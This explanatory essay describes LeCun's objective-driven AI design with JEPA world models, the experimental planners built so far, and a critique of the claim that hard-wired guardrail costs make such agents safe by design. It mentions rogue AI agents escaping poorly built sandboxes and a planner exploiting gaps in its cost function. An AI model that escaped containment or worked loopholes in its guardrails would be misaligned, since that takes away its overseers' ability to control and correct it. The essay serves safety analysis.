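# Objective-driven AI with learned world models, and the claim that it is safe by design

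## How an agent that plans with a learned world model works

Objective-driven AI is a proposed design in which a system chooses its actions by search. The system simulates the results of possible actions, scores those results with an explicit cost, and carries out the actions that score lowest. The predictions come from a world model, a learned model of how the state of the world will change if the system takes given actions. Part of the cost, the task cost, measures the distance from the current goal. Other parts, the guardrail costs, are fixed terms meant to give harmful predicted states high scores.

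The name and the best-known version of the design come from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning. He set out the design while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He presents the design as a safer route to human-level AI because the guardrails are part of the objective that the system minimizes.

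LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) gives the fullest description of such an agent. It offers a way to combine components, almost all of which others had already proposed, and LeCun claims no priority for them. The core procedure is what control engineers call model-predictive control: plan some steps ahead with a model, carry out the first action, then plan again. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s, as LeCun points out in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. They can derive a rocket's model from physics, but nobody can write down equations that predict what happens in a kitchen. LeCun therefore wants a neural network to learn the model, and most of the difficulty in the proposal comes from having to learn it.

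### Six modules and a mug of coffee

Suppose a household robot's owner asks it to bring a mug of hot coffee from the kitchen counter to the living-room table, and a small child is playing on the rug in between. LeCun divides the agent into six modules, and the robot needs all of them for this errand.

The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the state of the world. The numbers get their meaning from training, so programmers don't assign particular ones to a mug or a child. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a candidate action. It also estimates what the sensors miss, such as the floor behind a sofa.

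The cost module assigns each present or predicted state a single number, where lower is better. LeCun calls this number energy and likens it to discomfort. The actor proposes sequences of actions, improves them, and sends commands to the motors. The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs. LeCun suggests storing the state of the world there as separate entries, so that when a bottle moves from the kitchen to the dining room, the agent updates only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms.

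The configurator sits above the other modules and adjusts them to suit the errand. It primes perception for mugs and obstacles, sets subgoals, and changes the weights of the cost terms.

All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a slight change in one module's output, such as a slightly sharper turn of the wheels, would raise or lower the final cost. The planner's speed depends on this.

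### Learning to predict without predicting everything

LeCun expects the design and training of the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. In the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recounts about ten years of attempts to learn from video, in which models trained to predict the next frames pixel by pixel never yielded good representations. He thinks they failed because most of what fills a frame is both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind, or ripples on a pond. Text is easier to predict because a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, whereas nobody knows how to produce a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. The failures of one research programme don't prove that pixel prediction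 can't work, but they explain why LeCun chose an alternative.

That alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model trained to predict the latent state of future or hidden input instead of its pixels or words. Let x be the video so far and y the video that follows. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then tries to produce s_y from s_x. Training reduces the error

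E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)),

where D measures the distance between the real representation and the predicted one, and z is an extra input that stands for whatever x leaves undetermined.

To make such a model useful for planning, the trainers also give the predictor an action. In LeCun's example from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a car has a dashboard camera, and the predictor is told that the wheel has turned ten degrees to the right. It must then predict a representation of what the camera will record next. The recording provides the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) envisions doing most of this training through passive observation, and a smaller share by taking actions and recording the results.

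Because the error is a distance between representations, the encoders can drop details that the predictor cannot predict. The robot's latent state can omit the pile of the rug and keep the position of the child, but the basic training signal does not guarantee that the child's position will be kept. LeCun notes that the architecture of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines what gets represented, and he suggests adding outputs trained to predict variables that the designers know to be relevant.

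The freedom to discard detail also allows a degenerate solution, which researchers call collapse. Suppose the encoders return the same list of numbers for every input. The predictor is then always right, the error is zero, and the model is useless. One family of remedies, the contrastive methods, also shows the network mismatched pairs of x and y and trains it to give them a high error. LeCun argues against these because the number of mismatched pairs needed can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers to shape the training objective with four requirements:

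- s_x should carry as much information as possible about x;
- s_y should carry as much information as possible about y;
- s_y should be easy to predict from s_x;
- z should carry as little information as possible.

VICReg is one way to write the first two requirements as a formula. It first maps the representations to longer lists of numbers. Then, over a batch of examples, it penalizes any component of those lists whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, and any correlation between components. An encoder that returns a constant has a standard deviation of zero, so it incurs the first penalty. The fourth requirement is needed because if z could hold as much information as s_y, the predictor could ignore the past and copy the answer from z, and every conceivable future would again have zero error.

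### One planning episode

With a trained world model, the robot can plan. LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode-2, after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow, effortful "System 2". A planning episode for the coffee errand runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current camera images into a starting latent state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, one action a[t] for each step up to the planning horizon T, which is the number of future steps the planner simulates.
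3. The world model computes s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) for each step in turn, so that every forecast becomes the input to the next.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = Σ C(s[t]), with t running from 1 to T.
5. The actor alters the sequence so as to lower F and sends it back through the simulation, until it has found a cheap sequence.
6. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, or the first few.
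7. The memory stores the states and their costs, and the cycle starts again with fresh camera images.

Differentiability matters in the fifth step because it lets the actor compute the gradient of F, which is how much F would change for a small change in each action. The actor can then adjust the whole sequence at once in the direction that lowers F. An agent without a world model would have to estimate the gradient by trying variations in the real living room, which LeCun describes as slow and potentially dangerous. Gradients are less useful when the choice is discrete, such as whether to pass left or right of the sofa. For those cases he turns to older search methods, including dynamic programming and tree search, and he concedes that the optimization "may be very difficult in practice."

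If the child stands up just after the robot sets off, the next images produce a new starting state, and the actor discards the old plan and searches again. Replanning corrects for slightly wrong forecasts, provided the error shows up before it does damage.

Planning this way takes a lot of computation because each episode runs the world model many times. LeCun's agent also has only one world model, so it can deliberate about only one task at a time. The alternative is a reactive policy, or Mode-1, in which a network maps the present state directly to an action without running simulations or evaluating a cost function. LeCun intends it for practised skills and would train it to imitate the planner's choices.

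### What the agent minimizes

Everything the robot does in Mode-2 depends on the function C. LeCun builds it from two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s)

TC(s) = Σ v_j TC_j(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the agent's designers hard-wire. LeCun's candidates for a robot include terms for mechanical overload, dangerous heat and a low battery, a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, and something like empathy, which would raise the cost when humans are in pain. Safety guardrails are also part of the intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change it, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors." TC is the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost beyond what the planner simulates. The configurator can also use critic terms to represent a subgoal, such as getting the mug to the table.

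In an invented example, one critic term is the distance from the mug to the table in metres, with weight 1, and one intrinsic term is 1 whenever hot coffee is within the child's reach and 0 otherwise, with weight u. The planner looks four steps ahead and chooses the route with the lower total. On the route straight across the rug, the remaining distances are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the coffee is within the child's reach for two steps, so the total is 6 + 2u. On the route round the sofa, the distances are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the coffee is never within reach, so the total is 10. With u = 5, the rug route totals 16 and the robot goes round the sofa. With u = 1, the rug route totals 8 and the robot carries hot coffee past the child. The two routes tie at u = 2.

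In LeCun's design, the configurator sets the weights u, so it can change how much a guardrail term influences the plan for each task, even though the term's form is fixed. LeCun recognizes this risk and proposes that the configurator only change the weights in a simple sum of intrinsic cost terms, because more complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails." The configurator can modulate the critic more flexibly. LeCun does not specify a minimum weight for guardrail terms.

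He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and he leaves open how it could learn to split a complex task into subgoals. Four years later, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) proposed a controller with a related role. Their System M switches an agent between learning by observation and learning by action, and they would train it with an outer optimization loop modelled on evolution.

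LeCun (2024) separates the costs more plainly in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, applying the task cost to the final state of the plan and the guardrail costs to every predicted state on the way there. This division is sensible for the robot, because a plan that ends with coffee on the table satisfies the task cost whatever happens on the way, so something else has to score the earlier states. In the 2022 vocabulary, the guardrails are intrinsic terms, and the task cost corresponds most closely to a critic term that the configurator has directed at the current subgoal.

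Why specify behaviour through a cost at all? LeCun lists three other options: program each behaviour explicitly, train the agent to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer an objective from what experts do. He compares the cost directly only with explicit programming. Writing an objective is less work than writing a whole behaviour, and it survives surprises better, because a robot that minimizes distance to the table will still find a way when somebody has moved the sofa. (The comparison assumes that the objective is the right one.)

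The critic makes up for the planner's short sight. Imagine a plan whose last simulated state has the mug standing half over the edge of the table. Nothing has spilled yet, so the intrinsic cost is low, and the planner has no reason to object. To train the critic, the agent uses its memory, which holds records of the time, the state and the intrinsic cost at that time. The training procedure retrieves the state at some past time τ and the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference

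(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))².

If mugs near edges have tended to end up broken, the critic learns to assign a high cost to such states, and the planner avoids them without having to simulate the fall. The stored states may be ones the robot observed or ones the world model predicted during planning. The critic's estimates are only as good as this record, which contains no information about kinds of accidents that have never occurred in the room or in simulation.

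### Longer errands, and more than one future

LeCun's usual example of a long task, which he describes on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is a trip from New York to Paris. He starts in his office at New York University, and the quantity to minimize is his distance to Paris. Planning the whole journey as muscle movements, millisecond by millisecond, would take far too much computation. It would also be impossible, because no one knows in advance how long it will take to find a taxi or what the traffic will be.

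Planning therefore has to happen at several levels. At the top, a coarse world model represents states such as "at the university" and "at the airport", and searching over them gives two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. The first step sets the objective for the level below, which is to minimize the distance to the airport. Searching at that level gives a more detailed plan, going down to the street and hailing a taxi. Getting to the street requires reaching the lift, which requires standing up from the chair, and so on down to the muscles. Each level fills in details only when it has the information to do so.

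The 2022 paper proposes a stack of JEPAs for this. The upper model takes the lower model's representations as input and discards more detail, which lets it predict further ahead. An upper-level "action" is a condition that the lower-level state should satisfy by a certain time, and a cost module measures how far the state is from satisfying it. The coffee errand would break down into grasping the mug, crossing the room and setting the mug down. In the 2024 slides, LeCun attaches guardrail costs at each level. That same month, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels.

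So far the world model has made one forecast for each plan, but the same plan can have more than one possible outcome. The child may stay on the rug or run to the sofa, and the present images aren't enough to predict which. The input z, the latent variable, selects which possible outcome the predictor forecasts. Despite the similar name, it differs from the latent state, which describes how things are. With z = 0 the predictor forecasts a child on the rug, and with z = 1 a child at the sofa.

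The planner can then test one sequence of actions against many futures. If z can take k values at each step, a plan of t steps has k^t possible futures, so two values and ten steps already give 1,024. LeCun would sample some of them and prune the rest. The planner also needs a rule for combining the scores. It can minimize the average cost, or a mixture of the average and the variance to reduce risk, and the 2024 slides add planning for the worst case. In the coffee example, these rules can select different paths. A path close to the child may have the lowest average cost, because the child sits still in most futures, but it may also have the worst possible outcome of any path. None of the rules helps with a future that the world model cannot produce at any value of z, and LeCun counts the model's own inaccuracy among the sources of uncertainty.

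### Where the goal is

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no counterpart to the function C when it acts. Its developers first train it to predict text. Then, in the procedure that LeCun and Manyika discuss, people rate its outputs, and further training adjusts its parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. The model generates its answer one piece of text at a time from those parameters and the user's prompt, and whatever goal it can be said to have is spread across the two. LeCun acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. Dupoux and colleagues describe the difference as one of timing, because a reactive policy is optimized in advance, through training, while a planner optimizes just before acting. An engineer could therefore find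 the term that penalizes the robot for bringing hot coffee near a child, read it, and raise its weight without retraining the world model. The term still takes the learned latent state as its input, so its response to the actual room depends on what information the encoder has kept.

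## Which parts of the design exist today

Researchers have built the encoder, the predictor and the planner from LeCun's design and run them on simulated tasks and real robot arms. Four published systems, all co-authored by LeCun, follow the design closely enough to compare with it. None of the four has an intrinsic cost, a guardrail cost or a configurator. Their objectives contain only distances to a goal, with no term for keeping hot coffee away from a child, for example.

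### Four planners

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, avoided collapse by freezing an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and training only a predictor on recordings of six simulated tasks. In the most widely used task, Push-T, a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. The planner succeeded in 8% of Push-T trials when the predictor was trained on 200 recorded runs, and in about 90% when it was trained on 18,500. When Zhou and colleagues trained the predictor on four block shapes and tested it on two new ones, the planner succeeded in 34% of trials.

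Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), comes close to the division of labour that Meta AI envisioned in 2022, in which a system learns mostly from watching and a little from acting. The team ran it on real robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data.

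Both of these systems rely on a frozen encoder. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead trained the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, which is closer to the 2022 paper. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its training objective combines the prediction error with a second term that prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction.

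In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the components of such systems one at a time and assembled the best combination for each kind of task. They call this family of systems JEPA-WMs.

| System | Data for the predictor | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 2,000 random runs | Simulated maze | 98% |
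| DINO-WM | 18,500 runs, from expert demonstrations with added noise | Push-T | 90% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours of robot video | Real arm, pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | The same | Real arm, grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% |
| LeWM | 20,000 expert runs | Push-T | 96% |
| JEPA-WMs, best version | The DINO-WM recordings | Push-T | 70% |
| JEPA-WMs, best version | Robot video | Placing an object in a simulator | 31% |

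The rows can't be used to rank the systems. Terver and colleagues got 66% when they ran DINO-WM on Push-T, while Maes and colleagues got 92%, so the test conditions clearly affect the results a lot. Each figure for real arms is an average over only 20 trials. Those figures compare well with the results for Octo, a policy that Assran and colleagues trained to imitate recorded actions, which scored 15% and 10% on the two pick-and-place tasks.

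All four teams settled on the cross-entropy method for planning. It draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates each one, keeps the few that best meet the objective, draws a new batch around them, and repeats. LeWM's planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 30, and runs up to 30 rounds. LeCun's 2022 paper relied mainly on gradient-based planning, which has mostly worked less well in these systems. On Push-T, without replanning, Zhou and colleagues had a 28% success rate with gradient descent and 86% with sampling. Terver and colleagues found that gradients did well on simulated reaching tasks, where the objective improves smoothly towards the goal, but got stuck in mazes.

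Planning by sampling is slow. DINO-WM takes 53 seconds to plan one sequence of actions, and V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan a single action. A pick-and-place run lasts 18 actions, so planning it takes almost five minutes. A household robot this slow could not respond in time to a child who stood up. LeWM plans in under a second, largely because it represents each image far more compactly, but Maes and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

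### The cost is a distance to a picture

To set a goal, the researchers give the system an image of the finished task. The encoder turns the image into a latent state s_goal, and the planner minimizes

C = ‖s[T] − s_goal‖²,

where s[T] is the last state that the predictor forecasts. V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead of squares. In some tests Terver and colleagues add a second distance, computed from the robot's own position readings, with a weight of 0.1. In the vocabulary of the 2022 paper, all of this is task cost.

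The formula leaves out the steps before T, which the guardrail costs in LeCun's 2024 slides are meant to cover. Terver and colleagues say their objective could also include the intermediate predictions, but they use only the last one. So their software has a place for a guardrail but doesn't include one.

One reason to score a plan's intermediate states is unrelated to safety. LeWM-style planners often replan before they reach the end of the horizon, so a cost on the final state scores a moment that the controller never directly reaches. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that scoring the states along the way substantially repaired planning on several standard tasks. A guardrail would need the same change to the objective.

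The closest thing to a guardrail in the four systems is in V-JEPA 2-AC, whose planner considers only actions that move the gripper about 13 centimetres or less. Assran and colleagues set this limit because larger movements are rare in the training data, so the model's forecasts for them are less reliable. The limit does not depend on what the arm might hit.

People do the configurator's job. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner used the first as its goal for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. A planner that greedily reduces its distance to the goal can't do the task without such pictures. Work on planning at several levels has begun. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two 2026 papers on hierarchical planning with latent world models. One of them, *H-JEPA*, is about learning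 the levels end to end, which LeCun called an unsolved problem in 2024. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) credits recent studies with demonstrating the potential of hierarchical planning.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) adds a learned value function to this kind of planner. The function does much the same job as LeCun's critic, but the four systems have no intrinsic cost from which his critic could learn.

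The JEPA-WMs lack the latent variable z, which would let the predictor forecast several outcomes for one plan. As Terver and colleagues explain, a predictor that makes one forecast and trains on squared error learns the average of the possible futures. If the child may stay on the rug or run to the sofa, the forecast is a blend of the two states and may match neither. A planner that receives only this average cannot prepare for the worst case. The benchmarks barely expose this weakness, because in their simulated worlds the same action always has the same result.

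### Short horizons and stalled plans

LeWM plans 5 steps ahead, which covers 25 timesteps of the simulator. In the timed trials on the real arm, V-JEPA 2-AC planned one step ahead. Longer horizons are hard because each forecast becomes the input to the next, so errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The number of action sequences to search also grows exponentially. A robot with a one-step horizon and no critic would not foresee a spill until roughly when it happened, whatever guardrails it had.

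Planners also fail at points well within their horizons. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) tracked planners step by step through pushing tasks in 15 settings with various block shapes and image distortions. In 12 of the settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stays where it is while the world model keeps predicting progress. Stalls occurred even with familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar input cannot fully explain them. On DINO-WM and one other model, stalls made up 74–89% of the failures.

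The mechanism is clearest in a gradient planner that starts each search from its previous plan. The world model predicts that a small back-and-forth movement will bring the block closer to the goal. The dot makes the movement, misses the block and returns to where it began. The new image is almost identical to the old one, so the planner produces almost the same plan again. The cross-entropy method keeps the dot moving by sampling fresh plans, but in the three settings Lee and colleagues describe for it, the block still did not move in 90–99% of the failures.

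Replanning is supposed to correct wrong forecasts, but it fails here because nothing in the loop uses the forecasting error, even though every step shows that the block has not moved. Lee and colleagues added a memory of the forecasting errors made during the current attempt and fine-tuned the model beforehand on the planner's own attempts. Success with the T-shaped block rose from 53% to 79%.

Some failures came from parts of the system other than the predictor. In one maze, the agent got stuck even though the world model forecast the cost of standing still with an error of about 1%. Simple moves took the agent closer to the goal without lowering the cost, because the distance between latent states did not match the distance left to travel in the maze. When Lee and colleagues coloured the block red, the encoder caused the failure by losing much of the information about the block's angle,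 though the latent state still contained its position.

LeWM shows a similar gap without any distortion. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read physical quantities from its latent states in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The networks' estimates had a correlation of 0.999 for the cube's position but only 0.16 for its rotation about the vertical axis. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that versions of LeWM that had avoided collapse tracked a ball in the environment but neglected the ball that the planner was supposed to control. Adding an output that tied the latent state to physical quantities fixed this, much as LeCun suggested in 2022. The fix worked because the researchers knew which quantities mattered, and a guardrail's designers would have to know that too.

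### AMI Labs

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, intends to put guardrails into products. On its website, the company describes world models that let agents "plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails," and lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems it is building. The uses it names include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Its team includes Mike Rabbat, a V-JEPA 2 researcher, and the company says it will work with academic researchers through open publications and open-source software.

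The website does not explain what the guardrails would measure or how the planner would use them. Control engineers use its phrase "subject to" for a hard constraint, which every accepted plan must meet, whereas the guardrails in LeCun's 2022 formula are only weighted terms in a sum. One phrase on a company's website is weak evidence that the design has changed.

### What these systems can test

The four systems can test whether a planner achieves what its explicit cost specifies, and the results so far depend heavily on the task. They are harder to interpret as evidence about safety. A stalled robot usually harms nobody, so a failure to push a block is weak evidence of how often accidents would happen. A 4% failure rate is good for pushing blocks but would be terrible for keeping hot coffee away from children. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody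 can infer safety from predictive accuracy alone, because optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Researchers could test a guardrail on an existing system. Because the planner evaluates the cost at run time, they could add a forbidden zone to Push-T without changing LeWM's weights, then count how often the block enters the zone when the model had predicted it would stay out. Related research already offers some evidence. Wang and colleagues list SafeDreamer, from a different family of world models, as a defence at the planning stage, and other researchers have built safety filters that work on latent states.

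Other parts of the safety claim can't be tested yet. Researchers can't observe whether a configurator would learn to lower a guardrail's weight, or check that the intrinsic cost stays fixed while the rest of the agent learns, because current systems have neither component. Planning 25 timesteps ahead for a block on a screen also gives an agent no occasion to protect itself from being switched off. Evidence on those questions has to come from theory and from experiments on other kinds of agents.

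## What "safe by design" claims, premise by premise

LeCun makes the safety claim most fully in the slides of his 2024 Harvard lecture. He wants future systems to be "controllable & safe" and wants to achieve this "by design, not by fine-tuning." To do so, he proposes guardrail costs, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety." He applies them to every predicted state and at every level of planning, so the trip from New York to Paris would have guardrails on the choice of airport as well as on the walk to the lift. He concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction."

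He has kept to this position, using the same "by design" wording in a Paris talk in February 2025 (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). That July, he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails" (recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025).

A month later, LeCun named some of the guardrails. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, had proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people set, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he considers two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simpler ones. The Decoder's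 *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes one against running people over and another against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these hardwired objectives to animal instincts.

As LeCun explained "safe by construction" to Thompson, the architecture is supposed to make the system obey whatever objective and guardrails it has. This does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, because how to design or train guardrails that actually prevent dangerous behaviour is, he said, "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one either. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal, he took the same position in Seoul in October 2026, saying that checking safety constraints before each action will not be simple to achieve but is a matter of engineering. At its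 strongest, then, the claim is that the system's structure makes it obedient and that ordinary engineering work will produce good guardrails for it to obey.

The structure has another benefit, which LeCun gives little emphasis. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside analysis of his *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, points out that the agent has an explicit plan before it acts. If people can decipher the latent states in that plan, they can look for catastrophic ones and stop the agent in time. A system that maps observations directly to actions has no such plan to inspect.

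### Laws, jet engines and sandboxes

LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and he expects engineers to find good guardrails partly because people already know how to design objectives for human and superhuman entities. "It's called law making," he writes. The superhuman entities are presumably organisations such as companies. The comparison has some force, since no legislature has ever written down everything its citizens value, and most societies get by with incomplete laws.

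They get by partly because of things that a cost function lacks. When someone finds a loophole in a law, a judge can consider what the law was for. Most people would not scald a child even if the law allowed it, so the law only has to deal with the exceptions. A planner is restrained only by its cost terms, and it searches systematically for the lowest-cost plan they permit. Legislatures also amend bad laws, whereas LeCun wants guardrails to be immutable. Guardrails could still be corrected if engineers may replace them between versions while the running agent may not change them, but then someone has to be able to take the running agent out of service.

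Laws also need enforcement. LeCun expects AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrails, so anyone with the code can delete a guardrail term. He relies on "the Good Guys' AI police" to deal with AI in the hands of bad people.

LeCun also compares AI with aviation. He told Thompson that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner is to blow up, because engineers will refine AI as they have refined jet engines for decades. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk of major harm is small. The jet engine is a good precedent for eventual reliability but a worse one for the early years, since engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft safety from crashes.

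LeCun would do the early learning in sandboxes, closed test environments in which mistakes do no harm. In his slides, he proposes solving the alignment problem this way, by trial and error. The method requires sandboxes that contain the system, and LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). It also requires behaviour in the sandbox to resemble behaviour outside. A mock living room with a doll on the rug may be close enough for a robot carrying coffee, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that plans over months among people who react to it.

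### The contrast with language models

The other half of "by design, not by fine-tuning" is an argument that language models can't be made safe. In the 2024 slides it takes the form of an equation. Let e be the probability that any one token, meaning a word or part of a word, takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 times. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" and can't be made factual or non-toxic without a major redesign.

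The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so every token has the same risk of error whatever came before it. In real text, most tokens follow almost automatically from a few decisions. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 places where the model could go wrong, with a 1% risk at each, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

The other assumption is that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that at each step a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one gets repaired with probability r. Over a long answer, the chance that the reasoning is correct settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%.

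The equation has been a poor forecast of what language models can do. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they were not good for. In September 2026 he told a computer vision conference that AI writes code and wins mathematics olympiads, according to an edited Chinese translation, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). He explained in the same talk that language models partly make up for their lack of internal reasoning by generating far more tokens than the answer needs. If e were constant and errors permanent, those extra tokens could only make the answers worse. The models now also prove theorems, as LeCun acknowledged in Seoul, even though one wrong step invalidates a long proof.

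Checking explains part of the success. If a model gets a proof right 37% of the time and its attempts fail independently, ten attempts will include a correct one 99% of the time, and a computer can pick it out. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun calls systems of this kind "no longer pure LLMs." He could therefore say that the redesign has happened, but the equation would then apply only to a kind of system that developers have largely stopped relying on for hard problems.

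The permanence assumption holds for some harms. A robot can't take back spilled coffee the way a theorem prover can discard a thousand failed attempts. The assumption applies to planners too. If a household robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone on each errand and runs 20 errands a day, the chance of at least one injury within a year is 52%.

LeCun now has a better argument, about coverage. He told Manyika that developers fine-tune a model on common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of prompts that they did not train it on. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun physical AI revolution*, a summary of a podcast episode, reports his conclusion that nobody can ever guarantee a language model's behaviour. He also told Thompson that a prompt is "a very weak specification" of an objective, because its effect depends entirely on the model's training.

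A hand-written guardrail avoids part of this problem because the planner evaluates it for every new plan, even one unlike anything in the training data. But the guardrail's inputs come from an encoder and a predictor that also learned from a limited set of examples, and DINO-WM usually failed with block shapes that were new to it. LeCun has also softened the contrast with language models. He said at the Seoul event that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). 金融界 reports him saying that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them completely. Both statements can be true, but together they make the difference between the two approaches one of degree.

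### Six premises

LeCun does not set out the safety claim as a formal argument. It needs at least these premises:

1. The costs express what people want.
2. The costs read the right facts from the latent state.
3. The world model's predictions hold for the plans that the search selects.
4. The guardrails outweigh the task.
5. Every action passes through the planner.
6. Operators can still correct the system.

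The coffee errand shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that taking the route across the rug would burn a child. If the world model's predictions are accurate, the simulated states for that route include hot coffee within the child's reach. If the cost function interprets the latent state correctly and reflects what the parents want, those states score badly. If the guardrail outweighs the task, the planner chooses the route around the sofa, and if every action passes through the planner, the robot takes that route. Correction by operators is the backup if one of these steps fails.

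Whether the costs express what people want depends on the kind of guardrail. The kitchen-knife rule is clear, but it covers only a danger that somebody thought of. Submission and empathy cover far more, but they can conflict. If the owner tells the robot to hurry straight across the rug, submission favours one route and empathy the other, and the robot's choice depends on how the two are weighted. LeCun lists learning cost modules among his "problems to solve", and suggests giving low cost to trajectories that people have been observed to follow. A cost learned this way would capture habits that no one can put into words. It would also have its own long tail of poorly covered situations, since people rarely demonstrate what to do in an emergency.

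It is easier to get the right facts for some guardrails than for others. A rule against running people over depends on positions and speeds, while empathy depends on other people's feelings, which the robot knows only through its perception module's estimate. The 2022 paper, as quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, proposes a drive that lowers the cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". Such a term rewards the perception of joy, so a child who laughs while reaching for the hot mug would lower the robot's cost.

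For the premise about predictions to hold, it isn't enough for the world model to be accurate on average, because the search can favour plans that the model is too optimistic about, as Wang and colleagues warn. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes "planning with inaccurate world models" and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. In the conversation with Manyika, he suggests that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. That would help, but he wants the estimate for curiosity, so that the system takes actions with uncertain outcomes and learns from the results. A cautious robot near a child should avoid such actions. LeCun's list also includes curiosity, and he does not explain how a planner would choose between exploring and holding back.

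The guardrails' weights must be high enough to outweigh the task. In the coffee example, the robot walked past the child whenever u was below 2. The candidates must also include a safe plan, even if it is only to stand still, and the search must find it. If every plan the search finds brings the coffee within the child's reach, the planner will still choose the one that best satisfies its objectives.

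LeCun's own design makes an exception to the rule that every action passes through the planner, because the reactive policy acts without simulation or costs. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests that if engineers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might also start to learn its own policies, so some decisions would happen outside the part that people inspect.

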